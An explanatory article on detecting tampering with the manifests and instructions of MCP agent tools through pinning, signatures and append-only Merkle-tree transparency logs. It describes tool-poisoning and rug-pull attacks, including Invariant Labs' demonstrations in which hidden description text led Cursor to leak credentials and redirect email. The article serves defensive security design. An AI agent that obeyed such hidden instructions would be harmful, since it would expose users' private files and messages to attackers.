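# Public append-only logs for agent tool manifests and model-facing instructions

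## What is a tool manifest, and how can it change without anyone noticing?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write. One tool might look up a train time; another might send an email or delete a file. The model relies on a short text to determine what each tool does. Whoever runs the tool writes that text and can change it at any time. A transparency log is a public record that accepts new entries and leaves evidence if anyone alters or removes an old one. Such logs have exposed wrongly issued website certificates, and software projects now use them to record releases. They could perhaps also show when the text that steers an agent changes.

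That text usually arrives through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a client, such as a chat or coding application, obtain tools from a server. Anthropic started MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Arcade, a company that runs MCP gateways for businesses. MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month as of July 2026, according to the announcement of a new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

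### How a manifest reaches the model

The client opens the exchange with a request named `tools/list`. The server, which may run on the user's own machine or on a company's computers elsewhere, answers with a list of tool manifests. A tool manifest is the name, description and input schema by which a tool presents itself to a model. For a simple weather tool it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
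  "description": "Returns the current weather for a city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the city" }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The input schema formally defines what the tool accepts, in this case one required piece of text. The client gives the model the tool's name, description and schema along with the user's request. If the user asks whether to take an umbrella to New York, the model matches the question to the description and proposes a call to `get_weather` with "New York" as the city. The client sends that call to the server and returns the result to the model as more text.

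The schema contains its own description, "Name of the city". The model receives that text too, so changing it can matter as much as changing the main description. A manifest can also include a title and icons for display on the person's screen, so what the person sees may be quite different from what the model receives.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications should make clear which tools the model has and ask the user for confirmation before the model uses them. In a technical standard, "should" is weaker than "must", so a client that skips the confirmation can still comply. The specification's page on tools also does not require a client to ask again when the text of a manifest changes.

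### Other text that steers an agent

Manifests are one kind of model-facing instructions, which are any text supplied to steer a model. An MCP server can also send a general usage note in a field called `instructions`. Clients request this note as described in Model Context Protocol's *Discovery*, and many put it into the system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives a model before the user types anything.

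Such notes can have a large effect. On the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025) reported 40 sessions in which models reviewed the same code changes, half of them with a server note recommending a three-step procedure. GPT-5-Mini followed the procedure in 8 of 10 sessions with the note and 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 sessions with the note and 10 of 10 without it. The samples are tiny and both models are old by now, but the results show that one sentence from a server can change what a model does, and that the size of the effect depends on the model. The same post advised client developers to show these notes to users and let users turn them off.

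A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular job, such as issuing a refund, with a main file called SKILL.md. An official extension that lets MCP servers deliver skills became final on 13 September 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol working group responsible for it. The draft that Arcade described shortly beforehand allowed up to 512 files and 16 megabytes per skill. One advantage, as Arcade noted, is that a server can change a skill and every connected agent gets the new version without anyone reinstalling anything. This also makes it possible to change a skill without anyone noticing. OpenAI's first implementation instead copies a skill when the developer submits it, so later changes on the server do not reach OpenAI's users.

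### Digests and signatures

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing one byte gives an unrelated one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so a person who keeps those 64 characters can later check whether a text is the one they saw before, without having kept the text. An extra space changes the digest as thoroughly as a new instruction does, so comparing digests shows that the text changed but not whether its meaning did.

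A digital signature shows that someone holding a particular private key signed an exact text. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes a digest of the text and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the text, and the check fails if even one byte has changed. A valid signature does not show that the text is harmless, or that the signer gave everyone the same text. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

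### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

Tool poisoning means placing hostile instructions in a tool's manifest, where the model reads them and the user usually does not. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the agent-security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. They built a tool whose stated purpose was to add two numbers, put further instructions in its description, and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. When the user asked for a sum, the agent also read private files on the user's computer, including credentials, and sent them to the tool's server inside the call.

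Cursor did ask the user to confirm that call, which kept a human in the loop as the specification recommends. But the dialog showed a short name for the tool and, even when expanded, left out part of what the agent was about to send, so the user had no way to see the problem.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a hostile one with the adding tool. The hostile tool's description contained instructions about the email tool. The agent sent all messages to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the hostile tool. Anyone who wants to know what an agent was acting on therefore has to check the manifests of every connected server, including tools that do not appear in the record of the agent's actions.

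Both experiments rely on a general weakness of language models. In a post about MCP, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that they "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". A model receives the user's request and the tool's description as one stream of text, and nothing reliably stops it from following an instruction in the description as if the user had given it.

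In both experiments the description was hostile from the start, so a careful user could in principle have read it at installation and declined. A rug pull removes that chance by changing the tool after the user has approved it, so the approval no longer matches what the agent uses. In that notification, Invariant Labs argued from the design of MCP that this could happen, but did not stage a rug pull. An MCP server supplies the description afresh and can change it later. They compared this with package indexes such as Python's, where attackers have slipped harmful code into software that people already trusted. One of the remedies they proposed was pinning, which means storing the digest of an approved manifest and refusing or flagging any manifest that differs.

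The argument seems right to me as far as the protocol goes, because a changed list is perfectly normal in MCP.

 Servers may add, drop or reword tools whenever they like, and honest ones do so all the time.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

An MCP server can declare that it supports change notifications, and it should then notify any client that has subscribed to them. The notification indicates only that the list has changed, so the client has to request the list again and compare it with a saved copy of the old one to learn what changed. A server whose operator wants to hide a change can skip the notification. Clients can subscribe to changes in tools, prompts and resources (the files and data a server offers), but not to changes in the `instructions` field, which the model also reads.

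The version of 28 July 2026 made tool lists more stable, mainly so that clients could store and reuse them. A server must no longer return different lists to different connections, although the list may still depend on which tools the caller is authorized to use. Previously, a difference between two callers' lists did not prove much. Now it violates the standard if both callers have the same permissions. However, the standard gives callers no way to discover such a difference, and an attacker has no reason to comply.

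Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should also return tools in the same order each time unless the tools have changed, to support caching. The rule makes digests more stable too, because reordering the same tools would change the digest of the whole list. It does not set the order of the fields inside each manifest, and reordering those can change a digest without changing the manifest's meaning.

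Results now also carry two caching fields. `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the result as fresh. `cacheScope` is either "public", which lets a shared gateway give the stored result to any user, or "private", which restricts it to one authorization context. McCaffrey (2026) proposed both fields in *TTL for List Results* because many clients and servers struggle to keep open the long-lived connections that notifications need, and because clients could not tell a list that changes daily from one that changes every second.

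Suppose a client fetches a list at noon with a `ttlMs` of 300,000, which is five minutes. At 12:01 the server's operator rewrites a description and sends no notification. The client may keep using the old text until 12:05, and it fetches the new text the next time it needs the list. Nothing in the reply marks the text as new. The operator has not broken any promise, because McCaffrey defined the field as an estimate of freshness and expressly allowed servers to change a list before the time runs out. The proposal covers the case of a malicious server that sets an excessively long time, and rates the risk as minimal because clients can ignore the hint. That case is about a client stuck with old text, so it does not address a rug pull, which works by giving the client new text.

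Many developers never change the default settings. In the official Python kit, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, servers mark every result as immediately stale and private unless the developer chooses otherwise, and clients keep no result for more than 24 hours. With these defaults, a client requests the tool list again each time it needs it and accepts whatever the server returns. The same documentation describes "public" as a promise that every caller gets an identical result, which is useful but is still only the server's claim.

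Model Context Protocol's changelog, *Key Changes* (2026), lists nine major and twelve minor changes, none of which adds a digest or signature for tool definitions. The project's list of later changes included neither as of late November 2026. For skills, the draft that Arcade described has the server declare a SHA-256 digest for each fixed file, and one client, fast-agent, refuses files that do not match. But the server supplies both the file and the digest, so if its operator changes both, they still match, and only someone who kept the earlier digest will notice.

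### Detecting a change, judging it and preventing harm

A public log only has to let people other than the server's operator find out whether the text under a given name has changed or differs from what someone else received. Digests work well for this because the task is to compare bytes.

A digest shows that a description changed, but not whether the change is bad. The digest of `get_weather`'s description would change if someone added a sentence saying that temperatures are in Celsius, or one asking for personal details that a weather tool doesn't need, and the two new digests would look equally random. Somebody has to read the text, which can be hard to judge because legitimate instructions to a model are also commands. One of the useful notes that Model Context Protocol suggested for a database server directs the model to another server's tool for saving files. In Invariant Labs' email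 attack, one server's text also controlled the use of another server's tool. A filter that rejected every such reference would therefore reject good advice along with the attack.

To prevent harm, someone must also notice the change, judge it and block it before the agent acts. In the Cursor demonstration, a single call leaked the files. A log that revealed the new description a day later would have helped establish what had happened and who else was at risk, but the credentials would already have been leaked.

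Some changes also can't be seen in any record of manifests. The code behind `get_weather` runs on the server, and the server's operator could start storing every city a user asks about without changing the description. The model also reads the text that a tool returns, which differs from call to call by design.

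## Can pinning or signing catch a change without a public log?

In many cases, a client that has kept the digest of an approved manifest can detect a change on its own, before the model reads the new text. A public log might reveal the same change only hours or days later. Few clients make this comparison, however. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reported in March that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

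### Pinning, step by step

Two programs can write the same manifest differently, and not only in the order of its fields. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as 1 and Python as 1.0. Each version has its own digest, so the client first rewrites the manifest in a canonical form, meaning that fixed rules leave only one way to write it. One published set of rules, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces and line breaks between them, and writes each number in one way. The manifest of `get_weather` then becomes a single line:

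```json
{"description":"Returns the current weather for a city.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"city":{"description":"Name of the city","type":"string"}},"required":["city"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_weather"}
```

When the user approves the tool, the client computes the SHA-256 digest of this line and stores it under the server's address and the tool's name. Each time the server sends its list again, the client repeats the calculation. If the digests match, the client passes the manifest to the model. If they differ, it holds the tool back and warns the user, or refuses the tool outright. A pinning client would catch the description rewritten at 12:01 in the earlier example the next time it fetched the list.

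mcpseal, a free command-line program, works this way. It writes the digests to a file and then sits between the client and its servers, where it checks every manifest that comes through. If one doesn't match, mcpseal blocks it and shows the user the old description and the new one.

A team can also share one set of pins. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes how the database company does this for its AI Workbench project. The pins sit in a file alongside the project's code, so a changed tool description appears in code review like any other edit. The project also checks outside servers every week. This is less often than mcpseal, which checks at every fetch, and it would miss a description that changed and changed back between two checks.

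Nobody seems to have measured how much harm pinning prevents. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compared three MCP security benchmarks, none of which fully tested what happens when a tool changes after approval. The case for pinning rests on its logic, which is sound for the pinned text.

### What a pin leaves out

A pin protects whatever text the client saw first, even if that text was hostile. Security engineers call this policy trust on first use, because the client accepts the first copy without proof and flags only later differences. MCP Hangar is a product for controlling companies' MCP servers. Its *ADR-004* (2026) rejects pinning each tool automatically on first sight as a security risk, and instead has an administrator approve each new digest. That is better because somebody may read the text, but the administrator still sees only the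 copy that the server sent to that company.

The administrator has no official copy of the tool description to compare against. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. The paper reports that none of those records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. So a user who receives an odd description can't find out from the registry whether everyone else received it too.

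A pin also covers only the fields that go into the digest. mcpseal's digest covers the name, description and input schema, so it stays the same if the operator rewrites the server's general usage note. New instructions can also arrive in ordinary replies to tool calls. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) describes how one operator's server uses these replies to send updated guidance to clients that keep old tool definitions. For changes in behavioral guidance, the RFC states, "The model silently self-updates. The user never knows." The operator published this openly as a convenience, and it may well be one, but neither a pin nor a log of manifests would detect the new text, because it reaches the model outside the manifest.

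The largest gap in pinning and signing is that they can miss changes in the code behind a tool. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent test requests to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, and 7 of the tools began to respond differently even though the installed versions had not changed. Some changes in behavior are repairs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a call that could alter data in read-only mode in one version of the database server DBHub. A later version with the same schema refused the call. A public log of manifests has the same gap.

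### SEP-1766 and published digests

SEP-1766, a Specification Enhancement Proposal for MCP, would have every MCP server publish a SHA-256 digest for each of its tools. With a common rule for computing digests, an administrator could approve a tool's digest once, and every client in the company could check the tool against it. Two companies could also check whether they have the same tool definition by exchanging its 64-character digest.

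The client would still have to compute the digest from the text. Otherwise an operator could rewrite a description, keep sending the old digest, and pass the check. As with skills, an operator could also change the text and the digest together. The proposal would make pinning easier and more uniform, but the user would depend just as much on the first copy.

SEP-1766 has most likely stalled. It was open on 1 May 2026, when MCP Hangar's developers decided to build it without waiting for approval. It does not appear on the Model Context Protocol project's list of proposals, whose newest entry dates from 5 October 2026, and no title on that list mentions digests. Every proposal listed is accepted or final, so SEP-1766 had evidently reached neither stage under that number. Its absence doesn't mean the maintainers rejected it. Proposals used to be GitHub issues, and when the project changed this,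 Model Context Protocol (2025) let authors leave existing proposals where they were or move them to a new number. Under the project's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days becomes dormant, and its author can revive it later.

### Signed definitions

Signing deals with a different weakness, the lack of proof of who wrote a manifest. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which the publisher signs a tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions as one package. The client checks the signature against the publisher's public key, then compares the package with the version the user last approved. If the version number is higher, the client asks the user for approval again. If the number is the same but the content differs, the client logs tampering and also asks again. If the number is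 lower, the client logs a warning and follows its developer's policy.

Older versions deserve attention because their signatures remain valid. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* found that version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server creates a private code repository if the request doesn't specify which kind to create, while version 1.3.0 creates a public one. An operator who went back to the older version could expose code even though the tool definition was genuine and signed.

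ETDI can also use OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting a program limited access to an account. An identity provider that the client trusts issues a token tied to one tool, one version and a set of permissions. The client doesn't need to collect a key from every publisher, and the identity provider can revoke a token. This approach adds another party to trust and more work for everyone who builds a tool or client.

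Bhatt and colleagues are less clear about which changes require a new signed version. In one place they say that any change to a definition does, including a change to its descriptive text. In their security analysis they mention only changes to "security-relevant aspects", with permissions and schemas as the examples. A publisher who followed the narrower rule could rewrite a description without asking for approval, and the description is where Invariant Labs hid its instructions. Their own example of a rug pull, a wallpaper program that keeps its name and version but starts uploading financial documents, is also hard to catch with a signature. They suggest signing a digest of the formal description of the tool's backend interface, which would reveal a change to the interface, but a program can start uploading files without changing its interface.

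Sharif's MCPS avoids the ambiguity about descriptions by requiring the signature to cover the description as well as the name and input schema. Sharif notes that attackers mainly target the description. The client also pins each tool's digest. If a digest changes, the client can alert the user, reject the tool, or accept the new text. By default, it alerts the user at the lower trust levels and rejects the tool at the higher ones. But a tool whose name the client hasn't seen before has no pin, so the client just stores its digest. An operator can therefore add text under a new name without triggering the check for changes. A tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it, as Invariant Labs' email attack showed.

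MCPS is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The version of 21 August 2026 expires on 22 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. In MCPS, the client and server agree on their security settings during an opening exchange called `initialize`, which the Model Context Protocol had already removed in July.

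MCPS signatures have the usual limits. Sharif writes that developers should not treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. A publisher could also sign one description for most users and another for a single target, and both would pass verification.

### Why asking the user again may not help much

Pinning and signing usually end with a dialog asking the user whether to accept the change, which works only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

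The best evidence concerns requests to run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The effect is large, although Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published these figures to argue for an automated reviewer, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The coding agent's users rejected 39% of the plans it put to them, so people do push back on some kinds of request.

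How tired users become of tool changes therefore depends on how often tools change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days and found that about 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. At that rate, a user with 30 servers would see roughly one change a month. But Bharti measured only these server descriptions, which the registry caps at 100 characters, and the text of the tools probably changes more. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared servers' original tools with their latest versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

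Change was also very uneven in Bharti's data. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes, counting any change to a server's registry entry, while three-quarters of the servers he could follow for long enough never changed. If tool manifests follow a similar pattern, an alert about a server that seldom changes would be rare and worth reading. Users of the servers that change most often would get most of the alerts, nearly all for harmless changes, and an attacker who took over one of those servers would find its users already in the habit of approving changes. Acharya and Gupta describe a gradual version of the attack, in which a server's operator expands what a tool can do in small steps. Each approval makes the latest step the new baseline, so the user never sees the total change at once.

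### What only a shared record adds

If a client refuses every change until someone has read it, a public log adds the least for servers that people install as a package at a fixed version. Anyone can download the same package and read its tool descriptions, so the package index already partly serves as a shared record. In *Same Name, Different Server*, 73.1% of the version records list at least one package. But 35.9% list a remote address (some list both), and the operator of a remote server can send a different reply to every caller.

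For those servers, a shared record would let a new user check the first copy they receive, where a pin is weakest. The user's client could look up the digest and see whether and when the server's operator had published that text. A description written for one target would either be missing from the record, in which case the client could refuse it, or be there for everyone to read.

A public log would also help the publisher. Someone who steals the publisher's signing key can sign a hostile update and send it to a few victims, whose clients will accept the signature as valid, without the publisher seeing it. If clients required every update to have an entry in a public log, the thief would have to leave one under the publisher's name, where the publisher could find it. Sigstore, a signing service for software, works on a similar principle.

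MCPS partly solves this problem. Because the server signs every message, a user who received a hostile tool list would have dated proof of what the server sent. Two users with conflicting lists could expose the operator, but they would first have to find each other and have some reason to compare. A shared record would give them a place to compare lists. It would also spread the work of reading them, since one person who spots a bad change can warn everyone else, including the many users who have already approved it.

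None of this strictly requires an append-only log. A web page listing every version of every manifest would do most of it if everyone trusted whoever ran the page. But that person could quietly delete an embarrassing entry, and anyone who looked afterwards would see a list that seemed complete.

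## How does an append-only log prove that nothing was altered or removed?

Each time the operator of a transparency log adds entries, they sign a short summary of the whole list. Anyone who kept an earlier summary can later ask for proof that the current list still begins with the entries that summary covered, in the same order. The operator cannot produce this proof if any of those entries has been altered or removed. An ordinary web page of old manifests gives visitors no such summary to check it against.

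Everyone could download the whole list regularly and compare copies. This would work, but Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* calls it very wasteful of bandwidth and storage. A hash chain is a little better. The operator computes a digest of the first entry, then a digest of that digest joined to the second entry, and so on. The latest digest depends on every entry so far, but to check that it covers a particular entry, a client needs data about every later entry.

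*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the amount of data needed to prove that a log contains a given event. In a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one randomly chosen event was there, while the paper's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes. The prototype used a Merkle tree, a much older structure that combines digests in pairs until only one remains. People had mostly used Merkle trees to protect fixed data written by a trusted author. Crosby and Wallach assumed that nobody could trust the log's operator, and showed how to prove that a later version of a growing tree preserves all the events in an earlier version.

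### Building a tree of eight entries

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses nearly the same tree. Its specification, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), is better known as RFC 6962, and later log formats have reused its rules.

Suppose a log contains eight tool manifests, numbered 0 to 7, and entry 5 is the manifest of `get_weather`. The operator first computes a leaf digest for each entry, then combines neighboring digests in pairs. In the rules below, `||` joins two pieces of data end to end, and `0x00` and `0x01` are single bytes placed at the front.

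```
L0    = SHA-256(0x00 || entry 0)          and so on up to L7
N01   = SHA-256(0x01 || L0 || L1)         likewise N23, N45 and N67
N0123 = SHA-256(0x01 || N01 || N23)       likewise N4567
root  = SHA-256(0x01 || N0123 || N4567)
```

The result is a tree of fifteen digests, by convention drawn with the root at the top:

```
                        root
                /                  \
           N0123                    N4567
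          /     \                  /     \
       N01       N23            N45       N67
       / \       / \            / \       / \
     L0   L1   L2   L3        L4   L5   L6   L7
```

The root digest is 32 bytes long, but it depends on every byte of all eight manifests. If someone adds a full stop to entry 2, L2 changes, and so do N23, N0123 and the root.

The number of entries doesn't have to be a power of two. The operator splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, then splits each part the same way. Six entries, for example, split into four and two, so the root of a six-entry tree is SHA-256(0x01 || N0123 || N45).

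The two prefixes distinguish entries from inner digests. Without them, N45 would be the digest of the 64-byte string formed by joining L4 and L5. A dishonest operator could present that string as an entry. Its leaf digest would be N45, which is in the tree, so there would be a valid path from the invented entry to the genuine root. The entry would be obvious gibberish, but the same root could then match two different lists, so it would no longer prove what the log contained. With the prefixes, the hash input for the invented entry starts with a different byte from the input for N45, so the digests don't match.

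### The signed checkpoint

The operator now signs the root, together with the number of entries. This signed statement is a checkpoint. In the format that *Transparency Log Checkpoints* specifies, it is a few lines of text:

```
log.example/manifests
8
(the root digest, written as 44 characters)

— log.example/manifests (the signature)
```

The first line identifies the log, the second gives its size and the third gives the root. Certificate Transparency's version, the signed tree head, also includes the time.

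One signature therefore covers the whole log. The operator must never sign two contradictory checkpoints. Someone who holds two signed checkpoints with the same size but different roots can prove to anyone that the operator broke this rule.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose a client receives the manifest of `get_weather` and wants to know whether it matches entry 5. It already has the checkpoint. It needs only three more digests, L4, N67 and N0123, and these make up the inclusion proof. The client then works its way up the tree:

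1. It computes L5 from the manifest it received.
2. It joins L4 and L5 to compute N45.
3. It joins N45 and N67 to compute N4567.
4. It joins N0123 and N4567 to compute the root.
5. It compares this root with the one in the checkpoint.

The client must join the digests in the right order, which it can work out from the entry's number. For entry 5, which is 101 in binary, the client reads the digits from right to left. Each 1 means the digest from the proof goes on the left, and each 0 means it goes on the right.

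If the server had added a sentence to the description, the client would compute a different L5 and therefore a different root. To make the altered text pass, an attacker would have to find other digests that still produced the signed root, which is impractical with SHA-256.

The three digests need no signature because the client can check whether they lead to the signed root, so anyone can deliver them. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a service for looking up people's encryption keys that sends the proof and the checkpoint along with each key. The client can check everything without contacting the log, much as it would check an ordinary signature. A tool server could in principle deliver proofs for its own manifests in the same way, even if the client didn't trust it.

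### How large the proofs are

The client uses each digest in an inclusion proof to compute a hash one level higher in the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A proof for a log of n entries therefore has about log2(n) digests of 32 bytes each.

| Entries in the log | Digests in a proof, at most | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes |
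| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) used the RFC 6962 rules to build a log of the actions that AI agents take on a person's computer. Zhang reports inclusion proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries.

Crosby and Wallach's proofs, at 3,100 bytes for 80 million events, were more than three times the size in the table. Their design also included a path to the newest event, which could nearly double the number of digests and probably explains part of the difference. The difference is small compared with the size of a hash chain proof, which would have needed 40 million digests on average. Adding an event is slower with a tree, since the operator may have to update a digest at every level. Even so, their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core in 2009, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Tool manifests would have to change extremely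 often to overload such a log.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one checkpoint, so it doesn't rule out that the operator rewrote another entry and rebuilt the tree. To rule that out, the client needs a consistency proof, which shows that the log at a newer checkpoint only adds entries to the log at an older one.

Suppose the client saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and now receives the one for eight. The operator sends three digests, N0123, N45 and N67, and the client uses them to compute both roots:

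```
old root = SHA-256(0x01 || N0123 || N45)
new root = SHA-256(0x01 || N0123 || SHA-256(0x01 || N45 || N67))
```

N0123 and N45 cover exactly the first six entries and are used in both calculations, while N67 covers the two new entries. If the results match the two signed checkpoints, the first six entries are therefore the same in both trees. The client can confirm this without seeing any of the eight manifests.

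Suppose the operator rewrote entry 2 after signing the six-entry checkpoint. This changes N0123, so the operator has to choose which version to send. The original N0123 gives the correct old root but the wrong new root, because the operator built the new tree on the altered entry. If the operator sends the altered N0123 instead, the new root is correct and the old one is wrong. To get both roots right, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

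Removing entry 2 fails for the same reason. Every later entry moves up one place, so the first six entries are no longer the ones the old root covers.

Consistency proofs are also small. Laurie and colleagues give a bound under which the proof for a log of a billion entries needs at most 31 digests, or 992 bytes. Some proofs are much shorter. For example, a client that saved the checkpoint for four entries needs only N4567, because its old root is N0123.

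An operator could also edit an entry's stored text and leave all the digests unchanged. The roots would still match, and the consistency proof would succeed. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* points out that someone who requested the altered record without checking an inclusion proof wouldn't notice. Checking the proof would reveal the edit, because the altered text produces a different leaf digest. A full audit, which recomputes every digest from the stored entries, would also reveal it.

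This proof depends on someone having kept the old checkpoint. Someone who first sees the log after the operator has rebuilt the tree will find it internally consistent, so a log kept entirely by the party it is meant to hold to account proves very little. Zhang's system has this limitation. It protects the log from the agents it records, but a person with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves that case to future work, including anchoring the roots outside the computer.

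### Who has to do what

The guarantee therefore depends on several parties, and it has a gap wherever one of them is missing.

| Role | What they must do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Send each new version to the log before clients start using it | Honest updates look the same as unlogged, hostile ones |
| Log operator | Add entries in order, sign checkpoints, and give entries and proofs to anyone who asks | Nobody can carry out the checks |
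| Verifying client | Check an inclusion proof for the text it received, and refuse the text if the check fails | A server can send unlogged text to a single victim |
| Monitor | Read every new entry and look for ones that should not be there | A hostile entry stays in public view without anyone noticing |
| Witness | Sign a checkpoint only after checking that it extends the last one they signed | The operator can show different histories to different people more easily |

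One organization can fill more than one of these roles. In Valsorda's keyserver, the operator also writes the entries, whereas in Certificate Transparency the companies that issue certificates usually submit them to logs that others run. But a monitor or witness who works for the operator adds little assurance.

The operator doesn't have to be honest but must keep the log available. Laurie and colleagues forbid operators from imposing any conditions on retrieving or sharing a log's data, but neither that rule nor a Merkle tree can stop an operator from switching off the server. Crosby and Wallach aim to detect the destruction of records, not prevent it, and leave backup copies to other systems.

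As with the published digests of SEP-1766, the client has to compute the leaf digest itself from the exact text it will pass to the model. The client also needs the operator's genuine public key, since an attacker who could replace the key could forge an entire log. RFC 6962 doesn't describe how clients obtain these keys. Valsorda builds the key into the client program, which works well for one log, but users then have to trust whoever distributes the program.

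A monitor has the most work. Under RFC 6962, it fetches the latest checkpoint, verifies the signature, downloads all the entries, and confirms that they produce the signed root. It then checks the new entries at each new checkpoint for as long as the log runs. It also has to make sure that the checkpoint is recent. Valsorda's first version left this out, so the operator could have hidden new entries from monitors by continuing to serve an old checkpoint, with every signature and digest still correct. He later proposed checking when witnesses had signed, which takes about 15 lines of code.

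A log can expose tampering without everyone checking everything. According to Crosby and Wallach, an operator who knows that nobody will ever audit a particular checkpoint can tamper with the entries it covers. But if every checkpoint has some chance of being audited, an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. Crosby and Wallach's design also needs at least one honest auditor who hears about the checkpoints that other people receive.

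Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often do only some of the checks and then believe they have verified the log. Three of the four checks it lists test the operator's behavior, and only one tests whether the entries are safe to rely on. Ready-made software can check inclusion and consistency, but deciding whether an entry is safe depends on what the log contains.

### What the proofs leave open

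An inclusion proof works equally well for a false or harmful entry. If the publisher of `get_weather` logs a description that asks for the user's private files, clients will receive three valid digests for it. Laurie and colleagues state that logs don't detect wrongly issued certificates by themselves, so domain owners and others have to look for them. The log does prevent the publisher from later withdrawing the description and denying that it was ever there.

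That permanence also means nobody can remove offensive or private text. Valsorda dealt with this by logging only a digest of each encryption key and storing the key itself in an ordinary database. Monitors then have to ask the operator for the original keys, and they can't tell whether an operator who fails to produce one has lost it or is hiding a malicious key. The same approach would be more awkward for tool descriptions, because monitors have to read the text itself.

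The proofs also can't show that anyone submitted everything relevant. A consistency proof shows that the list has only grown, so a log will pass every such check even if a publisher never submits its hostile versions. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) describes the security of a transparency system as three steps: the issuer publishes every certificate, the owner of each name checks that it recognizes the certificates published under it, and browsers check that a certificate is in the log before accepting it. The last step gives the issuer a reason to carry out the first. If agents accepted unlogged manifests, an attacker would not log the hostile one. Even Certificate Transparency weakened the last step by letting browsers accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate soon.

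Finally, an operator can keep two trees, one with the hostile manifest for the victim and one without it for everyone else, and give both sides valid inclusion and consistency proofs. The two sides will discover the difference only if they compare checkpoints or require signatures from witnesses who refuse to sign both versions. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the successor to RFC 6962, does not specify a remedy and concludes that, without one, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

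## Why did Certificate Transparency succeed?

Certificate Transparency succeeded mainly because Google could make Chrome reject unlogged certificates. It also helped that the designers settled for a weaker check than a Merkle tree allows, and that website owners had to do almost nothing. Some of these advantages came from how the web issues certificates, which has no close equivalent for agent tools.

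### Certificate authorities and the DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name. Organizations called certificate authorities sign these statements after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers trust a fixed list of authorities and normally accept a certificate from any of them for any website. An attacker can therefore impersonate a bank with a certificate from an authority the bank has never dealt with.

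In 2011 someone impersonated Google this way. An intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT. One of the fraudulent certificates covered all of Google's subdomains, and in August an attacker used it to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, but warned that this was only a very rough guide to the number of people affected.

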